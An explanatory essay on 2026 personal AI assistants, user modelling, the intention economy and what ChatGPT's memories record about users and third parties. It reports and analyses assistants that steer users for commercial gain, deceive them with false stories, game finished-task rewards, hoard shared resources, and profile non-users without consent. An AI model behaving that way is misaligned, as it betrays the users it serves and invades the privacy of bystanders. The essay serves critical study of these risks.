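# Personal AI assistants that know their users: the risk of manipulation and the contest over who controls them

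## What is a personal AI assistant, and how does it model what its user wants?

A personal AI assistant is a system that keeps information about one user over time and advises or acts for that user across many tasks. Earlier chatbots mostly answered what the user typed and started each conversation with no memory of previous ones. The assistants that large AI companies launched in the autumn of 2026 read mail and calendars, keep working after the user closes the app, and use what they learn from one task in the next.

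Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse has its own cloud computer and browser, so it can open websites, fill in forms, send email and buy things while the user is elsewhere. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* that the assistant learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to each person. It connects to shops and travel sites, including Walmart, Sephora, Instacart and Expedia (Kumari, *Meta's personal AI assistant Muse arrives on Apple, Android smartwatches*). Wallpaper*'s review, *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, describes the access involved, which includes the user's inbox, calendar, messages, Facebook, Instagram, Threads and even some banking tools.

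OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with Dots. The user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, as Fried reported in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (2026). When a dot has no assigned task, it searches the connected apps in read-only mode for work worth doing. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot detected the missing bill, drew up an invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

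Google's version is Gemini Spark. According to *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026), it can organize information from Gmail in a spreadsheet and keep documents or calendars current under standing instructions, even when the user's phone is off. It asks for confirmation before it spends money or sends an email. Anthropic was last, releasing a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October for US subscribers who join a waitlist. Duet writes a morning briefing from the user's connected apps and, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, checks those accounts again every few hours. It starts with any memory already stored in the user's Claude account. Anthropic aims it at professionals and concedes that it is weaker at personal errands such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

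All four must accumulate knowledge about the user to work at all. Shivam explains that a tool for a single task needs only the information for that task, while a persistent agent needs enough context to resume old work and apply what came before.

The *provider* is the company or other body that runs an assistant and can change how it behaves for all its users. A *user model* is everything the system has stored or can infer about a user's traits, circumstances, preferences and likely choices. *Memory* refers only to the stored notes and past conversations that the assistant draws on in later sessions. *Personalisation* means changing the output to fit a particular user. A user model usually also contains facts about *third parties*, people who appear in the user's data, such as mail, photos and calendars, but never agreed to let the assistant record them.

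### How a user model builds up

The first layer of an assistant's model of its user is the current conversation. A language model writes by predicting each next word from the words before it. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment by adding the user to that prediction. Alignment means fitting a model's behaviour to human values or preferences. The probability $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ becomes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, where $w_t$ is the next word, $w_{<t}$ is everything before it and $U_i$ is the user. At minimum, $U_i$ is what the person has typed this session, which can already reveal a fair amount. For example, someone who asks for a quiet place to eat near the office has disclosed a taste and a rough location.

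Assistants can also keep notes that outlast the conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's notes have changed. In the April 2024 version, the model wrote a note only on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and the notes went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and writes memories from them, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system on that process. The newer system revises its own notes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once July is over. Users can read and correct a summary of the result, but most of what the notes contain is now the system's own summary of the user rather than what the user told it to remember.

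A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to retrieve the relevant notes and supply them with each new request. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a generic checklist. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and two makes of flash, recommends one trigger, and warns that it will not work fully with both makes of flash. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that limited space forces systems to summarize a user's history, which loses information. The provider decides what the summary keeps.

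Assistants can also infer what users want from their behaviour. Gârbacea lists engagement, edits and the flow of a conversation as implicit feedback, alongside explicit ratings and corrections. An assistant connected to a user's accounts has much more evidence, such as purchases, declined meetings and unopened newsletters. Kirk and colleagues consider profiling and invasions of privacy more likely when a system infers traits this way than when the user supplies them. This seems right, because people can't easily withhold information they don't know they are disclosing.

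The deepest layer changes the model itself. Developers usually train a language model using raters' judgements of which of two outputs is better. They fit a reward model (a second model that scores outputs) to those judgements, then tune the language model towards high scores. The same procedure can use one person's ratings. A full copy of the model for every user would be too expensive, but a small add-on set of weights is cheap, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such add-ons from a single graphics processor. She expects assistants to combine stored context for immediate needs with training for stable tastes. Training is less transparent, because a user can't find and delete a preference held in the weights as they could a stored note that says "vegetarian".

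### What people say, what they choose and what is good for them

Suppose a user tells her assistant that she wants to spend less on takeaway food, then orders it four evenings out of five. Her *stated preference* is for less takeaway, but her *revealed preference*, which an observer would infer from her choices, is for more. Her *interest* is what would be good for her, or what she would endorse on reflection. The assistant can't determine her interest just from what she says and orders, because she may be going into debt, or she may have a newborn and be right to order in.

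An assistant has plenty of data on the first two and almost none on the third. OpenAI's own memory tests, for example, check whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and constraints, and keeps up with the passage of time. These are sensible things to measure, but a system could pass all the tests and still help its user do something she will regret. Kirk and colleagues state that they do not claim personalised alignment leads to outcomes the user would endorse on reflection, especially where a system learns from implicit signals.

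Gârbacea addresses the related objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from, because they shift with mood, context and framing, and because what people say often contradicts what they do. She argues that communication style, expertise and topics of interest hold fairly steady, while urgency, tolerance for risk and appetite for detail depend on the occasion, so a good system should treat the two groups differently. This deals with noise in the data, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should follow a steady habit or a sincere resolution when the two conflict, as they do for the woman with the takeaways.

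### From choices to an estimate

The standard way to turn choices into a model of preferences assigns each option a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The chance that the person picks A over B then depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, and developers commonly use it to fit reward models to raters' comparisons. With no gap, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1, it is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. With a gap of 2, it is about 88%. The chance never quite reaches 100%, which allows for whims, slips and reasons that the observer can't see.

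An assistant needs to run the formula backwards, from choices to utilities. Take a traveller who repeatedly picks between a nonstop flight and a cheaper one with a stop. Let the gap be the utility of the nonstop flight minus that of the other, and suppose, to keep the sums small, that it can take only five values, all equally likely at the start. The traveller takes the nonstop flight four times running, and then on the fifth trip takes the one with a stop. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the observed choices, and rescaling so that the column adds to 100%, gives:

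| Gap in favour of nonstop | Chance of picking nonstop | Before any choice | After four nonstop | After the fifth trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |
| −1 | 27% | 20% | under 1% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 7% | 17% |
| +1 | 73% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| +2 | 88% | 20% | 63% | 39% |

Four choices raise the probability that the traveller leans towards nonstop flights from 40% to about 93%. The one that doesn't fit the pattern lowers it to 81% and changes the best guess from a strong preference to a moderate one. Even this small record of five bookings nearly rules out a preference for stopovers.

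The data reveal more when they include prices. If the traveller pays $80 extra for a nonstop flight but refuses to pay $200, the most they would pay is probably somewhere in between, and a few more bookings will narrow the range. A good travel agent and an airline would both like to know that figure.

The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same and that each choice is independent of the last, and real travellers break both assumptions. For example, the employer may have paid for every trip except the fifth. A chatbot with a page of notes doesn't need to work through such a table, since its estimate of the user is implicit in its answers. The formula idealises what any system does when it predicts choices from past choices, and it shows that a useful guess requires little evidence.

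### The case for learning individuals

People want personal AI assistants because they would like help with everyday tasks. When OpenAI launched an earlier daily-briefing feature, one of its executives, Simo, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that wealthy people have always had assistants who know their preferences and anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. She was selling a product, but people do have these chores. There also seems to be real demand. TechRadar's *Meta launches Muse AI agent for Apple Watch and Android Wear OS* puts Muse's American downloads above 10 million in the first 40 days. Downloads are better evidence of curiosity than of use, however, and the reviewer at Wallpaper* found that Muse mostly produced hopeful alerts about emails the reviewer would otherwise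 have ignored.

Another argument, which Gârbacea makes at length, is about fairness. Most language models learn from the pooled judgements of many raters, which in effect fits them to an average user. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. In the choice formula, that split gives a gap of about 0.4 in favour of directness. A model tuned to score well will then be direct with everyone, so 40% of users will always get the style they like less. The same 60% could also come from a population that leans mildly towards directness or from one split into two firm camps, and the pooled figure doesn't distinguish between them.

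The losses add up across traits. If users split 60 to 40 on each of formality, length and tone, and the splits are independent, only about 22% of users are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea also notes that the ratings come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people. She cites Arrow's impossibility theorem (1950), which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She uses it only as motivation, since the theorem concerns rankings and reward models work with scores.

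She concludes that models should learn individual preferences. She calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses, and cites gains of 15% to 30% over unpersonalised models on a benchmark of personalised text tasks. The case against averaging is strong, but the claim that nobody loses is weaker. It holds only where the model's estimate of a user's preferences is more accurate than the average, which it may not be when the model has little data on that user. It also leaves out the personal information that users have to disclose.

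Gârbacea herself identifies the largest risk. She warns that a model that understands a person's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could write the message most likely to persuade that person. It could also slowly shift what a user wants in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve the user's wishes. She thinks the danger is manageable if style and emphasis can adapt to the user while facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone. She adds that forcing majority preferences on all users is also a form of manipulation. But she overlooks that a uniform default, even one that suits someone badly, was chosen without knowledge of that person's weak points.

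Suppose that some influence adds half a point to the utility of one option in the choice formula. If the user preferred the other option by 3 points, the chance of picking the first rises from 5% to 8%. If the user was evenly torn, it rises from 50% to 62%. A small push therefore changes the most decisions when the choice is close, which is also when honest advice helps a person most. A good user model shows which decisions are close, and whoever controls the assistant could use that knowledge for *steering*, which means moving a user towards an option for a reason other than the user's own interest.

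## How has the risk been described, and by whom?

Writers were debating who should hold this kind of knowledge well before assistants could read users' email, and the first influential account was hopeful. The American journalist Doc Searls coined the term *intention economy* in 2006 and expanded the idea into a book of that name in 2012. An intention economy is a market in signals of what people plan to do. In Searls's version, customers send those signals themselves, using software that they own and that no seller controls.

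### Customers who announce what they want

Most online advertisers track what people read and buy, guess what they might want next, and pay to show them adverts. Searls considers this intrusive, and also wasteful because customers often know what they want and could tell sellers themselves. His example, in downes.ca's copy of *Where the Intention Economy Beats the Attention Economy*, is a customer who needs a stroller for twins downtown this afternoon. At present she has to search one company's site at a time. With what Searls calls *intentcasting*, her software would announce the need to all sellers at once and disclose only what the purchase requires. She could name the price she'd like to pay and set her own terms for the use of her data. Companies he calls *fourth parties* would act as her agents.

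This rests on an economic claim, that free customers are worth more than captive ones, even to the companies that sell to them. If so, sellers should eventually adopt the system out of self-interest. Searls presents the claim as a theory that a working intention economy would prove, and he concedes that nine years after the book there still wasn't one. In the book's opening chapter, O'Reilly's *The Promised Market*, he had placed his scenarios five or ten years ahead and warned that he was probably overestimating the speed. Don Marti (2012), who took part in Searls's discussions, reviewed the book in *The Intention Economy* and called it optimistic and dependent on other trends. The first difficulty he lists is unintended buying, which is serious because a shop that profits from it has little reason to wait for a list of what people plan to buy.

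AI agents have revived the idea of an intention economy. In ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026), Searls takes up Simon Taylor's argument about an agent that enters a market with clear instructions to buy a particular item within a set budget and other constraints. Advertisers then don't need to guess what the user wants and have no opportunity to create a desire. The argument works for purchases that the user has already specified. But people also ask for "somewhere nice for a week in May", and the assistant then has to fill in the rest from its user model, in whatever way its provider has arranged.

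Searls insists that an agent is truly personal only if an individual owns and operates it. He objects that today's assistants run inside the systems of very large companies. He accepts that people may rent the underlying models from those companies, provided the agent itself runs in the user's own environment. ProjectVRM gives the example of Peter Kaminski, who has worked since the spring of 2026 with assistants that keep all their memories and files on his own machine, although their computing power still comes from the cloud.

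Searls's allies have also produced a standard called MyTerms, which the engineering body IEEE published in January 2026 after nine years of work, according to ProjectVRM. A person picks a privacy agreement from a public list, the company responds, and both keep identical records, but the standard's weak point is that the company may decline the agreement.

### Whose side is the assistant on?

Searls divides the market into two parties, customers and sellers. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe alignment as a relation among four: the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which includes people who don't use assistants. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, which now runs one of the assistants in question.

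They consider an assistant aligned with its user when it benefits the user at the times the user asks and in the way the user expects. That definition covers only the relationship between assistant and user. More generally, they consider an assistant misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one party at another's expense, and they list six ways this can happen. The table illustrates each with a hypothetical example of an assistant helping a woman find a flat to rent.

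| Favoured | At the expense of | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | Talk her into the first flat it finds, because its training rewards finished tasks |
| Assistant | Society | Win her agreement with a false story about crime in another district, which she then repeats |
| User | Society | Reserve every viewing slot in the area so that nobody else can look |
| Developer | User | Put flats from a paying agency at the top of her list |
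| Developer | Society | Supply landlords with estimates of what tenants will pay, so that rents rise across the city |
| Society | User | Hide whole districts from her under a sweeping security rule |

Gabriel and his co-authors add two cases in which nobody gains. In one, the assistant harms its user by malfunctioning, for example by sending her deposit to the wrong account. In the other, it harms society, for example by treating some groups unfairly. They do not count an assistant as misaligned if it favours the user over the developer. Strong privacy protection, for example, might deprive a company of valuable data. They would call the result aligned even if it were not commercially viable, so the assistant that best meets their standard could be one that no company can afford to offer.

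They think misalignment is likely without deliberate effort. A company that wants a winning product will build what users like, which can fall well short of what is good for them. It may also profit from making users dependent. Harm to non-users is easy to neglect when it is spread thinly over many people. Part of the evidence comes from older technology, mainly systems that maximise engagement in ways that harm their users' well-being. When the list appeared, its claims about assistants of the kind now on sale were predictions.

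Much here depends on what counts as "disproportionately". A commission on hotel bookings favours the developer and somewhat disadvantages the user, but it might also pay for an assistant that she gets free. Gabriel and colleagues would leave the boundary to principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation, which is reasonable but gives no answer in the meantime. Their list of four parties also has no obvious place for the advertiser, who is formally part of society but influences the user through the developer.

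### Two warnings in December 2024

Kate Crawford (2024), in *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines*, an essay for Wired, argues that assistants get their power from intimacy. She reasons that people give deep access to something that feels like a friend, which allows the system to tailor what it shows to each person. Users feel in charge because they typed the request, but the training data, the design and the company's commercial aims have already shaped the answer. In her view, this influence is harder to see than censorship or propaganda because it comes as help the user asked for. Crawford also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered AI systems that pass for people, or "counterfeit people", the most dangerous artifacts in human history.

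The essay contains no data. Crawford was somewhat early in expecting agents that know a person's schedule, friends and movements to be commonplace in 2025. The assistants that most closely fit her description reached the public in the autumn of 2026. Her claim that such agents will make criticism seem absurd is harder to test, since a user could be content because of that effect or just because the product is useful.

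An older warning, MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, draws on its writer's experience running Cognea, a chatbot company, from 2007 to 2014. Tens of millions of conversations between people and bots convinced the writer that AI posed much more immediate risks than superhuman intelligence, along with tremendous opportunities. This is one executive's experience, but it concerns real users.

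A week after Crawford's essay, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge published "Beware the Intention Economy" in the Harvard Data Science Review. They use Searls's term to mean a market in which companies collect and sell people's intentions, which is close to the opposite of what he meant by it.

Chaudhary and Penn start from the attention economy, an idea that goes back to a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon. Advertisers can already buy attention immediately, through automatic auctions for space on a web page, or in advance, by booking a billboard for next month. Chaudhary and Penn expect language models to let advertisers bid on intentions as well. In an extract in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), they use the example of a film ticket. An assistant might suggest a film for this evening because a studio has just won an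 auction. Or it might wait until the user complains of overwork, then offer to book a film they had discussed earlier. It would tailor its wording to the user's age, vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery.

The second kind of bid requires the assistant to recognise a user's plan and remember it until a good moment to use it. Chaudhary says in a University of Cambridge account of the paper that some intentions are fleeting, but that those that persist would be the most profitable to classify and target. The paper argues that this differs from better-targeted advertising because it acts earlier, on what people want to want. It applies the argument to choices ranging from hotels to political candidates.

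As evidence they cite what technology companies have published or said in public:

- In 2023, OpenAI asked for data that expresses human intention, in any language, topic and format.
- The same year, a product director at the shopping platform Shopify spoke of chatbots that would explicitly get the user's intent.
- The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia has talked about using language models to work out intention and desire.
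- Meta released a dataset for understanding human intent, called Intentonomy, in 2021.
- Apple's App Intents, a 2024 system for connecting apps to Siri, lets developers supply predictions of what someone might do next.

They also point to CICERO, a Meta system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players have to infer each other's intentions and persuade each other.

These documents show that companies want to infer what people intend, but not that anyone is selling the result. OpenAI could have made its request simply because it needed training material. In software, "intent" ordinarily means what a user is asking for, which any assistant must identify to work. Chaudhary and Penn acknowledge this, describing the intention economy as more aspiration than reality when they wrote.

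The Conversable Economist blog raises a different doubt, about how much of this is new, since Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described in 1957 how business, media and politicians manipulate people's desires. The aim is old, but the means have changed more than this comparison suggests, because Packard's advertisers could not hear a customer say that she was overworked or book the ticket for her.

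The term has since taken on both more hopeful and more alarming meanings. *From Attention to Intention Economy*, by the design agency Huge, uses it favorably for brands that understand what people need and supply it. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* extends the warning to companies that bid to influence what a person will *ask* next, so that she becomes curious about expensive sustainable shoes before she knows she needs shoes. The paper acknowledges that this picture is probably too dystopian and may never come about in that form.

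### Surveillance capitalism and the agents of 2026

Chaudhary and Penn borrow part of their argument from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, whose 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* described how internet companies turn behaviour into revenue. A search engine, for example, records data about its users that it does not need to improve its results, such as the time of each search. Zuboff calls this excess *behavioural surplus*. The company uses it to predict what people will do and sells the predictions to other businesses. *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance* (2026) reproduces her diagram of this process.

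An essay on The Good Men Project applies this account to Muse, Dots and Claude Duet. Its author suspects that technology companies want to rebuild targeted advertising around agents, which can learn plans, priorities and spending limits that earlier systems had to guess from clicks. The author asks who controls the recommendation and who takes the margin when an agent knows what its user wants, what she can pay and which alternatives she is considering. The author claims that Meta intends to keep a percentage of the commerce that passes through Muse, but relies on the precedent of advertising for the other companies. The essay also hints that it may be more than coincidence that the launches fell within six weeks, but rivals racing to match one another would produce the same pattern.

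Personal assistants fit Zuboff's theory imperfectly. A search engine can do without most of its surplus, but an assistant can use nearly everything it collects, so its provider can justify the collection as part of the service. The dispute then shifts from what the provider collects to what else it does with the data. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that surveillance can be one-way, while the user of an assistant takes part willingly, and that the power lies partly in choosing which shared episodes to bring up. For instance, an assistant could mention last year's ruined holiday while its user compares insurance policies. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) connects this tradition to Crawford's by arguing that human-like AI serves surveillance capitalism because it wins people's trust.

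Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose the most developed remedy in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect agents controlled by dominant platforms, or by firms trying to displace those platforms, to deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They propose *agent advocates*, which users would control, and think these require public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and market regulation. Their proposal is close to what Searls wants, but he relies mainly on tools and contracts, while they also call for state action.

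| Description | What is contested | Who gains | Who loses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searls | Who tells the market what a customer wants | Customers, and sellers who listen | Firms that live on tracking and guesswork | Software and terms that customers own |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Whose claims the assistant serves | Whichever party it favours too much | Usually the user or society | Principles from fair deliberation, with limits on loyalty |
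| Crawford | A person's view of the world | Companies that design the agents | Users who believe they are choosing freely | None set out |
| Chaudhary and Penn | Plans that people have not yet settled | Platforms, advertisers and campaigns | Users, elections, the press and fair competition | Regulation and public awareness |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Control of the agent that acts for a person online | Dominant platforms | Users with little choice or privacy | User-controlled agents, open standards and regulation |
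| The Good Men Project | Recommendations, and the margin on each sale | Large technology companies | Users, as in the era of targeted advertising | Stricter privacy and advertising law that reaches agents |

Searls disagrees with Chaudhary and Penn less than the table suggests, because all three expect software to turn people's intentions into signals that sellers can act on. A traveller might say, "I need a hotel in Leeds on Friday and can pay $150." If her own software controls who sees this, she gets competing offers. If a broker sells it to one hotel, that hotel will probably charge her $150.

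### Three contests

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from treating three kinds of competition as one. Companies compete to provide a person's assistant. Shops, advertisers and campaigns compete to influence that person through whichever assistant she has. Users compete with one another, using assistants of unequal quality.

The contest between companies is the easiest to see because of the autumn's launches. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described his aim as "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Persuasion's *AI Is Capturing Interiority* describes a race for context, in which products that once competed for attention now compete for affection, trust and loyalty. This competition can protect users, since a company that steers them badly may lose them to a rival. But users have to notice the steering and be able to leave without losing everything their assistant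 has learned about them.

Once a company has won that contest, a second can begin among those who want to influence users through its assistant. When people shop through an assistant, sellers have to reach them through it. Some would pay the provider, as in Chaudhary and Penn's auction. Others could write their websites to appeal to assistants, as businesses already do for search engines, and the provider might dislike this as much as the user does. A ban on paid placement would therefore remove only part of the pressure on assistants to favor particular sellers. Mass political persuasion, which some writers treat as a possible route to catastrophe, is also part of this second contest.

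The contest among users would continue even if every assistant were perfectly honest with its owner. Suppose two people want the same flat. One has an assistant that finds the listing within seconds, drafts an ideal application and predicts how far the landlord will bargain, while the other checks a website after work. Gabriel and colleagues worry about users who outcompete people without assistants at work or in access to goods and public services, and conclude that an assistant should be "loyal but not too loyal". But cheap assistants might narrow the gap between people with human staff and everyone else.

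The usual solution to the first two problems is to make the assistant more loyal to its user, but this can make the third problem worse. For example, an assistant that would do anything for its user would reserve every viewing slot in the city.

### What would remain if users paid the whole bill?

Several of the claims above are observations: companies want lasting access to people's accounts, executives have spoken openly about inferring intent, and Searls reports that the market he predicted did not appear on schedule. The auction of intentions, the agent that quietly alters its user's view of the world and the return of targeted advertising inside assistants were all forecasts when they were described. Earlier technology supported some of these forecasts, but precedent can't establish how often an assistant changes what its own user chooses.

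A provider whose only income was subscriptions could not run the auction Chaudhary and Penn describe, because it would have nothing to sell to bidders. It also could not trade in predictions, as Zuboff describes, or take a percentage of each sale. The Good Men Project essay is partly right that an intermediary can extract value and consolidate power even when users pay by subscription. The provider could raise its price for people who can't easily leave, and it could favour its own calendar or shop, but it would have no financial reason to prefer one outside hotel to another.

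Charging for subscriptions instead of selling advertising would change a company's motive to create dependence but not remove it. An advertising business earns more when people spend longer with the product, while a subscriber who chats all day pays the same fee and costs more to serve. But the company still needs her to renew, and flattery or a growing store of memories that she can't take elsewhere might keep her subscribed as well as good advice would.

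Other claims hardly depend on who pays for the assistant. Training can reward an assistant for talking its user into the easy option, whether or not the company gains by it. Crawford's point about design also still applies, because someone has to choose the defaults and decide what a summary leaves out. Searls would object to a corporate assistant at any price, because his complaint is about who owns and operates it. Outside sellers could keep tailoring their websites to influence the assistant.

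Competition among users would probably get worse without advertising and commissions. That revenue can pay for a free assistant, and without it the quality of a person's help would depend more on what she can afford. Among applicants for the same flat, for example, the one with the expensive plan would see the listing first.

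## What do assistants learn about their users and about other people?

European privacy law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right to study what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, who requested their histories and donated them. The volunteers came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe.

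When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool, and each call is recorded in the user's data. The researchers searched these records and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced them contained almost 23,000 user messages, so ChatGPT saved a memory about once every 11 messages.

### What ChatGPT had written down

The study reports that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories on its own initiative, a figure repeated in press accounts. The researchers searched the message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". They found them in 84 cases, about 4%, and attributed the rest to ChatGPT. The search terms were all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But even if people had made three times as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would still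 have started nearly nine in ten memories. The search found no requests from 40 of the 65 people.

The other figure quoted from the paper is that 52% of memories held psychological insights, but most of these entries were less intimate than "insights" suggests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each memory according to whether it mentioned any of seven kinds of mental state. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model about 93% of the time. Of the memories with some psychological content, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, which an assistant could hardly work without. Emotions appeared in 14% of them and beliefs in 11%.

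Some entries go well beyond that. One recorded a fear of failure over big career decisions, and another recorded that the user felt lonely despite having friends and family. A third recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money was short and doctors were hard to reach. That entry would help an assistant give better advice, but a dishonest assistant would also learn from it that the user had few other places to check what it said.

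Dash and colleagues also looked for personal data as European law defines it, and for the law's "special categories", which include health and religion. The results look quite different depending on whether one counts memories or people:

| Content | Share of memories | Share of people with memories |
|---|---|---|
| Some mental state | 52% | 97% |
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |

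Health was the most common special category, with health information stored about 35% of people. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT does not store sensitive information unless the user asks, so its practice seems to have fallen short of that policy. But the legal labels are less reliable than the psychological ones, because the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on only 74% of the sample they checked.

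The abstract describes 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users said. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's conversation or earlier memories. A long history will contain most common words anyway, and an early mistake would count as support for a later one. The paper's other check is more informative. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories, directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

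Providers also hold more than these notes. The researchers trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to every message, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The models produced many more notes, and between 32% and 35% of them had sensitive content, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's. What ChatGPT remembers therefore depends on a setting that OpenAI can change. OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory system in 2026, so these proportions may have changed.

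### Facts that nobody stated

One user in the study asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, though the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked ChatGPT to give what was apparently a fictional character a more interesting occupation, but not travel writer or photographer. ChatGPT saved a memory that the occupation had changed to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand.

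An assistant can make more revealing guesses by putting several facts together. Suppose Nadia has connected an assistant to her email. Her colleague Owen, who has never used one, joins a thread about a weekend away. He writes that he can't promise anything after June, asks whether their contracts require one month's notice or three, and apologises for missing Thursday's lunch again because he has to be across town. The assistant could guess from these details that Owen is looking for another job, even though he never says so.

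Suppose that 10% of colleagues are job-hunting at any time, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that job-hunters are four times as likely as other people to avoid commitments after June, ten times as likely to ask about notice, and twice as likely to keep missing lunch. Each clue multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 10 \times 2 = \frac{80}{9}$$

Odds of 80 to 9 correspond to a probability of about 90%. The remark about June alone would have raised the probability to only 31%. The numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the clues are independent, which real clues often aren't. For instance, a rumour of redundancies would explain both the remark about June and the question about notice, even if Owen had no plans to leave. A system that treated those clues as independent would overestimate the probability that he plans to leave by a wide margin.

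An assistant with memory can also combine clues that arrive at different times, such as a remark from March and a calendar entry from May, long after the person who made the remark has forgotten it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for latent privacy risks that arise across sessions in this way.

Meta designed Muse to look for such patterns. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* summarises a TIME investigation, which found that Muse can infer goals its user has not stated and identify which prompts work best on that person. One internal example is that a user may respond better to short nudges after 10 pm. Muse also analyses each day's conversations overnight. Meta did not dispute the findings, but they do not show how often Muse's guesses are right.

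### How good is a guess?

Staab and co-authors extended this question to language models in 2023 by having them guess personal attributes from ordinary text. An accuracy figure from any such experiment means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the best guess made without the text. In the example above, someone who guessed "not job-hunting" for every colleague would be right 90% of the time while knowing nothing about any of them.

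Someone who takes the same questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, will change some answers. This limits how accurately a model can use a person's interviews or records to predict their answers, because no model can reliably predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat. To account for this, researchers can divide the model's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduces their own answers on a retest.

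Suppose that people repeat 80% of their answers when asked the same questions again, and that a model using interviews with them predicts 60% correctly. The model is then 75% as accurate as the people themselves (60/80). If a guess from age, sex and region alone would have got 50% right, the interviews added 10 points out of a possible 30, or a third of the possible improvement. The 75% measures how closely the predictions match people's answers, while the third is a better measure of how much the private information contributed.

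An assistant's notes can accurately record what users said without predicting what they will do. Dash and colleagues compared ChatGPT's notes with what users had said, not with what they did afterwards. The two can differ, as they did for the woman who kept ordering takeaways.

### How someone without an assistant ends up in one

Nadia's assistant collected information about Owen through ordinary steps. Nadia let it read her mail, including the thread with his messages. The software picked out his name, linked it to earlier messages from the same address, and stored what seemed useful. Nobody had to search for Owen or take any interest in him. An assistant could collect information about people in much the same way from a group photo captioned with names and a place.

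Nobody asked for his consent. The permission screen appeared on Nadia's phone and concerned her account. He can't opt out either, because he has no settings to change and probably doesn't know the assistant exists. He could stop writing to Nadia and to every other friend who might have an assistant, but they could still mention him to their assistants.

Nadia could always remember what Owen told her, though she would probably forget the missed lunches. Email companies have stored people's letters for decades, but an old message in an archive has no effect until somebody searches for it. An assistant can combine the same facts, keep the conclusion and use it in another task without anyone having looked for it.

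In October 2026, Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, asked Muse through its normal chat to copy and share its own software files, and gave what he obtained to WIRED. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, the files describe an hourly process that can create "a page for every person in the user's life", including colleagues and people the user merely follows. A page has sections for facts, history, the relationship, things in common, open threads and ways to strengthen the relationship.

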